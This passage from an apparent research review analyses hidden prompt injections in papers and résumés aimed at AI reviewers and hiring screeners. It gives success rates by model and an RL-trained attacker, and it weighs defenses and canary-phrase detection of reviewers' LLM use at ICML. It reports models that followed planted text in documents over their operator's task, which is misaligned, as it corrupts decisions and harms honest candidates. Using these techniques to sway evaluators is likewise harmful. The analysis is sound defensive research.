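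Without a warning, the models changed 608 of 720 verdicts (84.4%). With one, they changed 553 (76.8%), and Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning doesn't meaningfully help. But the models had accepted most of the clean manuscripts, so most of the hidden text was meant to cause a rejection, which no author would want. The results look different when attempts to cause acceptance and rejection are counted separately.

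| Model | Reject to accept, no warning | Reject to accept, warning | Accept to reject, no warning | Accept to reject, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 of 27 | 17 of 27 | 124 of 153 | 133 of 153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 161 of 165 | 145 of 165 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 177 of 177 | 177 of 177 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 88 of 148 | 67 of 148 |
| All | 58 of 77 (75%) | 31 of 77 (40%) | 550 of 643 (86%) | 522 of 643 (81%) |

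For text that favors the author, the warning cut the rate of changed verdicts from 75% to 40%, a larger effect than it had overall. This result comes from only 77 cases, and 40% is still far too high for a journal to accept.

The changes from accept to reject are harder to interpret. With the warning, Claude Opus 4 reported the hidden text in 98.8% of manuscripts but still turned 67 acceptances into rejections. It may have followed the hidden text, or it may have rejected the papers because someone had tampered with them, and the counts don't show which. A test that uses only hidden text that favors the author avoids this problem.

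Each model judged each version only once, so some verdicts might have changed on a second reading of the clean file. Claude accepted 82.2% of the clean manuscripts. Even if its verdicts had nothing to do with the manuscript, two runs at that rate would disagree only 2 × 0.822 × 0.178 ≈ 29% of the time. Without the warning, Claude changed 57.2% of its verdicts, well above 29%. With the warning it changed 38.9%, so chance could explain much of that figure.

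Other results on warnings are mixed. In an informal trial, Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. When Choi and colleagues gave models strict reviewing instructions, two of three still accepted every manuscript that contained hidden text. A warning is easy to add and may help, but removing the hidden text is more reliable.

### Tests of newer models

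*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* compares the largest number of recent models. It had 12 models rate 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, with and without a simple hidden instruction. For each model, the table covers only the papers it rated below 8 without the instruction. The percentages combine the published results for three conference years.

| Model | Rating rose | Rating reached 8 or more |
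|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% | 56% |

The newer OpenAI models and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the instruction far better than Google's Flash models did. Part of the gap in the last column arises because GPT-5.4 rarely gave any paper an 8, so a small rise seldom took one over the threshold. But severe scoring doesn't explain the gap in the first column, where any increase counts. The study ran each version once, so some of GPT-5.4's 9% may be ordinary variation.

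The choice of papers also made a large difference. With the same instruction, GPT-4o mini raised its rating for 96% of the low-rated NeurIPS 2022 papers but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. On Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction had the largest effect, and its position also mattered. An operator who tries one instruction on a few papers could easily underestimate how much hidden instructions can change the verdict.

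Zhao and colleagues, who also raised scores by altering papers' figures, report that written instructions had an attack success rate of 0.80 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest of eight models. The rate was 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for GPT-4.1. An attack counted as a success if the overall score rose by at least one point out of 10, such as from 3 to 4, so a rate of 0.80 doesn't mean that Claude would have accepted 80% of the papers.

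The hidden instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score across eight aspects by an average of 14.14 points, or about 1.8 points per aspect. Its reviews also contained an average of 2.6 fewer critical comments and only 1.1 more favorable ones, so the instructions worked mainly by suppressing criticism. These results don't show that Sonnet is eight times as vulnerable as Claude Haiku 4.5, because the two studies used different papers, instructions and scales.

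The newest model in any of these tests came out in May 2026. Later models need their own tests, because a model's results don't reliably predict its successor's. Gemini 3 Flash was about as easy to manipulate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5.4 was much harder to manipulate than GPT-4o mini.

### Attacks that learn, and a defense that learns

Instructions written by a trained model are a harder case than a single untested one written by an author. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write the instructions, rewarding it when a paper's score went up. They trained it against DeepReviewer, an open model built for peer review, then tested its instructions on 300 papers with three commercial models not used in training. "Wrongly accepted" is the share of the real conference's rejected papers that the model would accept, and the correlation is between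 the model's scores and the human ones.

| Model | Wrongly accepted, clean | Wrongly accepted, attacked | Correlation, clean | Correlation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 51.6% | 0.255 | 0.215 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.9% | 84.1% | 0.365 | 0.100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5% | 86.2% | 0.357 | 0.090 |

GPT-5.4 was again the most resistant, but the trained attack had a much clearer effect on it than the simple instruction did in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. The two Gemini models did worse, and their scores under attack had almost no connection with human reviewers' judgments.

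GPT-5.4 was also the worst judge of clean papers. Its scores correlated least with the human scores, and it would have rejected 55.2% of the papers that the conference accepted. A journal that chose it only for its resistance to manipulation would get a reviewer that is not very accurate.

To defend against the attack, Xin and colleagues trained DeepReviewer to give an attacked paper the same review it had given the clean version. They then trained a new attacker against the improved reviewer, improved the reviewer again, and repeated the cycle. The table shows the share of papers wrongly accepted when different models wrote the instructions. Without an attack, 30.1% were wrongly accepted.

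| Model that wrote the instructions | No defense | Defense trained once | Defense trained in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |

Against the Qwen3-4B attacker, the full defense undid (48.3 − 38.2) / (48.3 − 30.1) = 55% of the damage. It undid 42% against Qwen3-8B and 45% against Llama. Most of the benefit against the Qwen attackers came from the first round of training, and later rounds added only one to two percentage points. On clean papers, the defense slightly improved the reviewer's accuracy. But it requires access to the model's weights, so a journal that uses a commercial model can't apply it.

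The alternatives that Xin and colleagues tried were not obviously better. With an added warning, the system still wrongly accepted 43.6% of papers. PromptGuard, the detector that missed most hidden text in résumés, cut that figure to 10.6% when the system rejected every paper with a flagged section. But the system also rejected 88.1% of the papers that deserved acceptance.

Zhao and colleagues also use their library check on text, comparing each passage with known instructions. The check found the hidden text in all 17 of Lin's papers that they could test, while GPT-4o, judging on its own, found it in 11. Those papers repeat a few near-identical phrases, which makes the hidden text easier to match with known instructions. The trained attacker would be a harder test because it writes new text for each paper.

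Xin and colleagues also found that hidden instructions made a paper's ratings vary less from one review to another. Their system produces four reviews of each paper. In 140 cases, the standard deviation of the four ratings averaged 0.88 for clean papers and 0.09 for attacked ones. Attacked papers usually received a 6, the lowest accepting score, in all four reviews. Getting the same borderline rating from several runs is a reason to check the file for hidden text, but it isn't proof, since some reviewing systems give similar scores to almost everything.

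### When the model notices

A model that receives page images along with the text may detect hidden words. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Imitation*, using 50 rejected papers with hidden text. Their own system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and reads each paper in three passes, detected the manipulation in 8. It treated most of those cases as serious ethical violations and the rest as accidents that the authors should correct.

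The system's average score rose only slightly, from 6.44 to 6.70 out of 10, but the standard deviation rose from 0.67 to 2.10, so some papers' scores must have moved a lot. If the system had cut the eight papers it caught to a score of 2, the other 42 would have averaged (50 × 6.70 − 8 × 2) / 42 ≈ 7.6, more than a point above the clean average. This split is hypothetical, but it would give a standard deviation of about 2.05, close to the real one. Teo and colleagues confirm that the hidden text strongly influenced the reviews from all the systems they tested.

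The score from another system, AgentReview, rose only from 5.68 to 6.11. AgentReview nearly always gives scores between 4 and 6, so its scores would change little whatever the paper contained. When Teo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate a score from the text of AgentReview's reviews, the estimate rose from 5.51 to 7.19. An editor who read only the review text would have been misled more than the change in AgentReview's own scores suggests.

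An average can therefore hide both successes and failures, so a tester should look at the result for each paper. The model detected 8 in 50 manipulated papers and missed the other 84%, so an editor still needs to compare the page with the stored text.

### Are better models easier to steer?

Keuper noticed that the models his instructions failed to influence were mostly the ones that couldn't follow the review form. DeepSeek-R1 70B gave ratings that weren't on the scale in 70% of its reviews, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 56%. He speculated that the ability to follow instructions precisely makes a model more vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues go further and state that stronger models are often easier to influence.

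The idea is plausible, since a model that can't carry out an instruction can't carry out a hidden one either. But the evidence for it comes largely from models that failed at the task. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the model with the lowest attack success rate, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, produced a usable review only about 62% of the time. They acknowledge that its low rate reflects poor capability rather than security. The commercial models they tested don't show a clear trend either, since GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o but had a slightly lower attack success rate.

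Among models that can do the job, the more capable ones aren't consistently easier to sway. Sahoo and colleagues found no increase in acceptance for GPT-5 with any of their 15 types of instruction, and at most one extra paper in 50 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Acceptance rose far more for some much weaker open models, by up to 86 percentage points for Mistral Small and 82 for Gemma 3. Size doesn't explain this, since Qwen3-30B is about as large as Gemma 3 and showed little or no increase with most types. Gemini 2.5 Pro did prove easier to sway than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepting up to 13% more papers compared with at most 4% more. But each commercial model was tested on only 50 papers, so the difference is four or five papers.

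A better explanation is that following instructions and choosing whose instructions to follow are separate skills. Hidden text can't influence a model that is unable to follow it, which explains why the weakest models appear safe. Among models that can follow it, much depends on whether the developer has trained the model to put the operator's instructions above anything in the document. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, both capable recent models, fits this explanation. But none of these studies tested it directly, and the companies publish too little about their training to confirm it or rule it out.

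### Raising a score without hiding anything

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding any text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a 2026 experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. That is less than the roughly two points the trained attack added on the Gemini models, but a file check can't detect this kind of rewriting.

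*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) also argues that authors can game AI peer review by revising only the presentation. But revising for clarity is legitimate, and human reviewers reward it too. An editor can measure the effect with the earlier test, by having the system score a paper before and after a rewrite that leaves the results unchanged. If the verdict often changes, it depends more on the writing than on the science.

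## How common hidden résumé text is, and who gains from it

The 18 preprints were found by searching for typical phrases, so nobody knows what share of authors hide instructions. The evidence on résumés is better. Zhang and colleagues ran the faster of their two detectors, which is rule-based, on 196,682 résumés from hireEZ and flagged 2,030 (1.03%).

| Where the résumés came from | Period | Résumés | Flagged | Data injection among those flagged |
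|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate-matching product | July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 993 (1.19%) | 90.5% |
| Employers' applicant-tracking systems, which store and sort applications | July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 1,037 (0.91%) | 95.7% |

Zhang and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, but the detector also flags some honest applicants. If its precision of 86.1% holds for all the résumés, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flags were correct, or 0.9% of all résumés. Nobody knows how many cases the detector missed, so the true share could be above or below 1%.

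Very few of these applicants tried to instruct the model. The percentages in the table imply about 94 instruction injections in the first set and 45 in the second, or roughly one résumé in 1,400. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University news release, describes the whole 1% as résumés with hidden instructions, which overstates the number about fifteenfold.

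Around 60% of the instruction injections combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its task and then supplying a verdict. About another 28% simply asked for a good result. Zhang and colleagues found no text that software had computed to steer a model. Such text usually looks meaningless to people, and the detector could have missed it because GPT-5 makes the final decision and might mistake meaningless text for a formatting accident.

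A correct flag doesn't prove that the applicant meant to cheat. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text. Akdemir and Levy (2025), who work at the job site Indeed, write in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* that a third-party tool may have added the hidden text to résumés on the site without permission.

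The rate of hidden text differed little between groups of applicants. In the matching product, the detector flagged 1.26% of people with a master's degree and 1.07% of those with a bachelor's. It flagged 1.40% of people with 15 to 20 years of experience and about 0.8% of those with more. People with PhDs had the lowest rate, 0.56%, but that figure is based on only seven flagged résumés. Technology workers had the most flagged résumés because there were so many of them; their rate was not unusual. These differences don't help a recruiter judge an individual, since more than 98% of résumés were not flagged even in the group with 15 to 20 years of experience.

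Fortune (2025) reports a much higher figure from a survey by Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, in which 41% of US job seekers admitted using hidden text or prompt injections to get past AI. The survey counted people, while Zhang and colleagues counted résumés. If 41% of applicants hid text in one application out of 40, about 1% of résumés would contain it. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question. The 1% measured by Zhang and colleagues is the better guide for an employer who wants to know how many résumés contain hidden text.

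### Why most applicants hide skills

Many screening systems parse a résumé into fields, such as employers, education and skills, and then compare the fields with the job's requirements. If a job requires Python, SQL and Tableau, and an applicant's visible résumé mentions only Python, adding the other two in white text raises the match from one of the three skills to all three, possibly before a language model judges the candidate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that parsing usually discards a hidden instruction to hire the applicant, or that later steps ignore it, because it is not a skill or a job title.

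They didn't test this explanation, and the examples from Indeed count somewhat against it. Akdemir and Levy print 13 hidden instructions from real résumés, ten from the summary field and three from skills. Parsing apparently kept these instructions, so they could still influence the result if a language model later reads those fields.

Applicants may have kept using an old trick, which would explain the pattern just as well. The hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés from 2019 was already mostly skills, experience and wording from job advertisements, and few employers screened with language models then.

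Listing skills in hidden text is not especially effective when a language model reads the whole résumé. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 150 pairs of jobs and candidates from LinkedIn data and had models label each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden text and counted each rise in the label as a success. The table covers seven of their 12 model settings.

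| Model | Hidden keywords | Hidden invented experience | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 40.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 19.2% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2% | 26.8% | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 28.9% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.4% | 99.6% | 82.6% |

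Invented experience worked better than keywords in all 12 settings. A job history looks like evidence that the candidate is qualified, more than a list of words repeated from the advertisement does. But the invented experience also included a line calling the candidate a perfect match, which may explain part of the difference. Mu and colleagues also added the text as web-page code, with labels that revealed it was hidden. Text extraction from a PDF usually removes such clues, so hidden keywords might do better in a real file.

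The last two rows are hard to interpret because, with minimal reasoning, the GPT-5 models raised the label after almost any addition. Without a control test using neutral hidden text, we can't tell whether the content mattered. More reasoning reduced GPT-5 mini's rates to between 9% and 21% for these three types.

### A falling share and a rising number

In the applicant-tracking data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell back into its earlier range, reaching 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hidden injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years.

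The matching product shows a similar decline, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Its monthly figures varied between 0.8% and 1.6%, but much of that variation is due to chance. With about 4,900 résumés a month and a true rate of 1.2%, the detector would flag 59 on average, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 44 to 74, or rates between 0.9% and 1.5%.

Kingery, however, reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025, and Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, repeats the figure. It probably refers to the estimated number of manipulated résumés in the matching product, which Zhang and colleagues calculated as

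number of manipulated résumés = share flagged × total résumés received.

If the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold while their share fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, the total number of résumés grew by a factor of about 7 × 1.5 / 1.0 = 10.5. The increase therefore came from the larger volume of résumés, not from applicants becoming more likely to hide text. The number matters to a company that has to check every flagged file, but a recruiter estimating how far to trust a flag needs the share, because precision depends on it.

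Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of detection caused the later fall. Both are guesses. The share would also fall if applicants switched to hiding text in ways the detector's four rules don't cover, or if the mix of employers supplying the data changed.

### One added sentence in a pool of ten

These figures do not measure whether the hidden text worked. The résumé data did not include hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues avoided testing live systems because that could have harmed real applicants.

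In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model an advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic résumés in random order, and asked it to rank them from 1 to 10. They then added either a sentence praising the candidate or an instruction to rank the candidate above everyone else. Neither added any qualifications, so the tests resemble the rare instruction injections more than the hidden skills that most applicants who hide text use. The model received the résumés as plain text, so the tests did not cover extracting text from résumé files.

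In one kind of pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. The table shows the average number of places a candidate gained from being the only one with added text, based on 100 rounds. The numbers in parentheses are the share of cases in which the candidate rose at all.

| Candidate | Model | Sentence of praise | Direct instruction |
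|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.158 (86.2%) | 4.086 (85.4%) |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o mini | 0.638 (7.4%) | 2.364 (59.7%) |
| Stronger, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.456 (59.2%) | 1.964 (79.0%) |
| Stronger, mixed pool | GPT-4o mini | 0.112 (13.6%) | 1.028 (49.0%) |
| Weaker, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.038 (41.0%) | 6.496 (93.2%) |
| Weaker, mixed pool | GPT-4o mini | −0.044 (6.8%) | 2.636 (45.6%) |

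One of ten equal candidates starts in place 5.5 on average and can't finish above first, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. The average gain with DeepSeek was 4.158 places, or 92% of that maximum. One sentence of praise usually moved the candidate to first or second place.

GPT-4o mini's small average gain of 0.638 places came from a few very large jumps. Only 7.4% of candidates rose at all, so those who did must have gained at least 0.638 / 0.074 = 8.6 places on average, almost the whole distance from last to first.

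Weaker candidates gained more from direct instructions partly because they had more room to rise. When a model ranks all the stronger candidates above all the weaker ones, the stronger group starts in place 3 on average and the weaker group in place 8. The average gain from moving one candidate to the top is therefore at most 2 places for the stronger group and 7 for the weaker group. DeepSeek's gains of 1.964 and 6.496 are close to these limits.

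With direct instructions on DeepSeek, at least about 90% of the weaker candidates outranked a stronger one, which is far more often than the "occasionally" that Baxi and colleagues report. The weaker candidates started 8th or better on average and gained 6.496 places, so their average finish was 1.504 or better. If a share q of them reached the top five, the average finish could be no better than q × 1 + (1 − q) × 6, so q must be at least about 90%. Any weaker candidate in the top five has outranked at least one stronger candidate.

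Their conclusion that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality also has an exception. With DeepSeek, a direct instruction gained an average of 4.23 places in the mixed pool, slightly more than the 4.09 among equals. Praise was less effective when experience differed, gaining 2.25 places instead of 4.16.

These results come from one job, two models and résumés that differed only in experience-related details. Real résumés differ in more ways, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

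### Why the gain shrinks as more applicants inject

Baxi and colleagues also added text to several résumés at once, with 30 rounds for each condition. When DeepSeek evaluated equal candidates, the average gain from added text fell steadily as more candidates used it. The share who rose approached zero once about 80% of the pool had added text. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern for direct instructions, but praise had little effect however many résumés included it.

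Some of this collapse follows from ranking itself. Suppose N equal candidates apply and m of them inject. Before anyone injects, each has an average rank of (N + 1)/2. The best possible outcome for the injectors is to take the top m places, which gives them an average rank of (m + 1)/2. Their largest possible average gain is therefore

(N + 1)/2 − (m + 1)/2 = (N − m)/2.

A candidate can move up only if others move down, so in this best case the other N − m candidates lose m/2 places each on average. The table shows the results for a pool of ten. The last two columns are for the case where the top three get interviews, so everyone would have a 30% chance if nobody injected.

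| Candidates injecting | Largest average gain | Average loss for the others | Injector's chance of an interview | Other candidates' chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 4 places | 1 place | 100% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places | 60% | 0% |
| 8 | 1 place | 4 places | 37.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 places | – | 30% | – |

Hidden résumé text can harm honest candidates even when it barely helps the people who use it. When eight candidates inject hidden text, they gain at most one place each, but the two honest ones drop four places and lose any chance of an interview.

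Applicants still have a reason to inject despite the collapse. Baxi and colleagues compare each candidate's rank with the rank they would have had if nobody had injected, but an applicant deciding whether to inject is comparing their own rank with and without injecting, given what the others do. If nine others have injected and the model always puts injectors first, the tenth candidate finishes last without injecting and in place 5.5 on average with it, a gain of 4.5 places. A lone injector gains the same amount. In this best case, injecting gains a candidate (N − 1)/2 places on average, however many others inject.

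Arithmetic explains only part of the collapse. Suppose eight of ten equal candidates inject hidden text, and the model moves them to the top but otherwise keeps its order. An injector fails to rise only by starting above both honest candidates, which happens one time in three, so two thirds of injectors should rise. On DeepSeek, the share was near zero when about this proportion of candidates injected.

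In the mixed pools, too, Baxi and colleagues found that the benefit of praise fell toward zero as more of the weaker group used it. Competition among injectors can't explain this, because they still had stronger candidates to overtake. If all five weaker candidates injected and took the top five places, their average rank would rise from 8th to 3rd. The models may give less weight to a sentence that appears in many résumés, though the experiments didn't test why the effect weakened.

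Hidden text is far too rare among real applicants for competition between injectors to eliminate the gain. If 1% of résumés contain it, an injector in a pool of ten has a 0.99⁹ ≈ 91% chance of being the only one. A job with 200 equally qualified applicants would attract about two injectors, who could gain up to (200 − 2)/2 = 99 places each. Whether they gain anything depends on the system.

### When each résumé gets its own score

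The ranking formula doesn't apply when a system compares each résumé with a fixed standard. Moving one candidate from "no match" to "potential match" doesn't change anyone else's label. If hidden text raises the label for 29% of the candidates who use it, as invented experience did on Claude 3.5 Haiku, there will be about three undeserved upgrades among ten users and 29 among a hundred. The success rate doesn't fall as more candidates use the trick, and the employer gets more unsuitable candidates to interview.

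Such upgrades can go to people who are clearly unsuitable. Mu and colleagues had three people with hiring experience label 61 pairs of jobs and candidates, and all three agreed that 19 candidates were no match. The models rejected 94.7% of these candidates when their résumés contained no hidden text, but upgraded 42.2% when they did, averaged over all models and types of hidden text. That average includes the GPT-5 settings that upgraded nearly everyone, so the rate would be lower for many individual models.

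Akdemir and Levy tested a system that scores a résumé from 0 to 4 on each of an employer's criteria, where 0 means no evidence that the candidate meets it. They ran 1,200 tests, one for each combination of ten instructions, five OpenAI models and 24 ways of presenting the task. They counted a test as a success for the attacker if the share of zeros fell by a statistically significant amount.

| Model | Tests in which the instruction succeeded |
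|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% |

These figures don't give an applicant's chance of success, because each test covered 50 candidates at once. The standard for success was also strict. With 485 criteria per test and a correction for all 1,200 tests, a fall in zeros from 34% to 25% would not have counted, though it could help many candidates. But a typical applicant may gain less than the table suggests. Akdemir and Levy repeated each instruction three times in the résumé, which they had found more effective than using it once, and plain orders like those in real résumés succeeded in 16.7% of tests, compared with 46.7% for the most effective of the ten instructions.

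Defending against hidden text can also harm honest applicants. When Mu and colleagues told a model to reject anyone who tried to cheat, the share of unaltered résumés it accepted fell by more than a quarter, from 46.2% to 33.7%. Akdemir and Levy instead told their models to ignore any manipulation and score the résumé as usual. They saw no harm to unaltered résumés except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer, but they looked mainly at the share of zero scores rather than the overall quality of the scores.

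The model that screens a résumé can matter more to an applicant than hidden keywords. On 463 unaltered pairs, Mu and colleagues found that a small DeepSeek model labeled 80.3% of candidates as potential or strong matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 19.9% that way. Hidden keywords raised the label for only 18.5% of candidates on the DeepSeek model and 8.3% on Gemini.

Few employers can interview everyone who passes a fixed standard. If hidden text helps too many candidates pass, the employer has to raise the standard or rank those who passed. Applicants who hid nothing may then miss out on an interview, even though their first score didn't depend on anyone else's résumé.

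## Using hidden instructions to catch people who hand their work to AI

Conference organizers and teachers have also used hidden text to catch people who hand their work to AI. Before sending a paper out for review, an organizer hides an instruction in it that tells a chatbot to include a recognizable phrase. If a reviewer uploads the paper to a chatbot and submits the answer, the phrase appears in the review. Unlike the hidden text in the 18 preprints, this instruction is not meant to affect the verdict.

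*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, a philosophy site, suggests that a hidden mark such as a made-up citation may be the most ethical defense against chatbot reviews. It adds that ICML, the machine-learning conference, accepts hidden prompts meant to detect AI use by reviewers. An author interviewed there said the main difficulty is that a reviewer who notices the trap can easily avoid it. The planted phrase must therefore look ordinary enough for a careless reviewer to leave it in, yet be rare enough to count as evidence.

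### Why the organizer draws the phrase at random

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why organizers shouldn't just search reviews for words that chatbots overuse. A reviewer who naturally writes that way would be falsely accused every time. Writing habits also change, partly because people now read so much chatbot text. And a conference checks thousands of reviews, so even a rare coincidence will eventually lead to a false accusation.

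Their method has three steps:

1. The organizer makes a list of phrases and draws one at random for each paper.
2. The organizer hides an instruction in the PDF telling a model to use that phrase in its review.
3. When the reviews arrive, software looks in each one for the phrase drawn for that paper.

Suppose a reviewer works without a chatbot and uses n of the W phrases on the list. The draw didn't depend on the review, so the probability that it picked one of those n phrases is n/W. The reviewer's style affects n, but the organizer can count n directly, so the error rate doesn't depend on any assumption about how people write.

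One of the lists has 1,200 possible openings for a review. A review has only one opening, so the probability of a chance match is at most 1/1,200. If every reviewer started with one of the listed openings, 10,000 human reviews would produce about 8 false flags (10,000/1,200). Only 1.2% of 10,022 reviews from the 2021 ICLR conference, written before ChatGPT existed, started with one. At that rate, the expected number of false flags in 10,000 reviews falls to about 0.1, which means roughly a 10% chance of accusing at least one innocent reviewer.

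For a large batch, the useful measure is the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly flagging even one item. The usual way to control it, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. With a 5% limit and 10,022 reviews, the permitted error probability for each review is about 0.000005. A single phrase drawn from 1,200 can't provide strong enough evidence to meet that limit, so the correction would prevent the organizer from flagging anyone.

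Rao and colleagues use a less wasteful rule. They count every appearance of a listed phrase in all the reviews together, before looking at which phrases the organizer drew. The family-wise error rate can't exceed

total appearances / W.

If this figure is too high, the software sets aside some reviews or phrases until it falls below the limit, usually starting with reviews that contain many listed phrases.

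They tested the rule on the 2021 reviews, adding 100 machine-written reviews that contained the drawn phrase. The table shows the results with the family-wise error rate limited to 1%. The fourth column gives the share of marked reviews that kept the phrase after another model reworded them.

| Kind of phrase | Phrases on the list | Average number in a human review | Survived rewording | Machine reviews caught |
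|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up citation | 109,989 | 0.032 | 94–100% | 100% |
| Opening words | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0% | 6% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 4.564 | 81–95% | 0% |

The citations, each a common surname with a year, appeared about 420 times in the whole batch. Divided by the 109,989 citations on the list, that is about 0.4%, below the 1% limit, so the software could check every review. The openings appeared about 220 times, which is about 18% of the 1,200 on the list. To get down to 1%, the software had to discard all but 12 of those appearances, which removed most of the machine reviews along with the human ones. The software did not wrongly flag any human review with any of the three lists, but it caught enough machine reviews to be useful only with the citations.

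The method also works only if the model follows the hidden instruction. With white text at the end of the paper, the made-up citation appeared in 95 to 100% of reviews by four commercial models of the time. The technical term appeared in 82 to 95% of reviews by three of them, but in only 45% of those by OpenAI's o1-mini. Moving the instruction for the opening words from the end of a paper to the middle cut GPT-4o's compliance from 80% to 21%. An organizer therefore has to test the marked files on the chatbots that reviewers use.

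### What ICML did in 2026

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For 2026, it offered two policies. The conservative one prohibited all use. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers.

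*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers also stated which policy they preferred, and that the conference did not apply the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy. Everyone the organizers later penalized had agreed to work without an LLM.

For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction to use both. If a human review contains ten dictionary phrases, the probability that these include both of the drawn ones is

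10/170,000 × 9/169,999 ≈ 3 in a billion.

Requiring two phrases instead of one greatly reduces false flags. Reviewers under the ban wrote roughly 53,000 reviews. If each contained ten dictionary phrases, a test with one phrase would produce 53,000 × 10/170,000 ≈ 3 false flags, while a test with two would produce about 0.00016. ICML's stated family-wise error rate is 0.0001, which matches this calculation if a typical review contains about eight dictionary phrases.

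That rate covers only coincidental matches. A review would also match if the reviewer found the hidden text and quoted it in a complaint, because the review would then no longer be independent of the draw. A person therefore read every flagged review to make sure it didn't merely mention the hidden instruction.

In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The test then flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The organizers deleted those reviews and also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because each had used a model in more than half of them.

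ICML's harshest penalty applied to reciprocal reviewers, who had to review other papers because they had submitted their own. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal, and ICML rejected their 497 submitted papers, about 2% of all submissions. Some of these papers already had a full set of reviews. The rejections also affected co-authors, whose own conduct the test hadn't covered.

### Why 795 is a lower bound

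*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the result with two other measures of AI use under the ban: an anonymous survey after the conference and a check of a sample of reviews with Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector.

| Measure | What it counts | Result under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | About 1.5% of 53,000 |
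| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted any use of a model | 22.5% of 732 |
| Pangram | Reviews rated "AI" or "mixed" | 47.8%, estimated from a sample |

The first two rows are counts of different things, but the gap remains if we count people in both. Of the roughly 11,000 reviewers who worked under the ban, 506 were caught, or less than 5%.

Models that didn't follow the instruction explain little of this gap. If models followed it 80% of the time, the corrected count would be 795/0.8 ≈ 994 reviews, still under 2%. Most of the gap probably comes from uses that don't put the phrases in the review. The two most common uses in the survey were polishing and understanding the paper. A reviewer who pastes only a finished draft into a chatbot for polishing won't include the phrases, and neither will one who asks it to explain the paper and then writes the review alone. The method was also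 public for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless cases.

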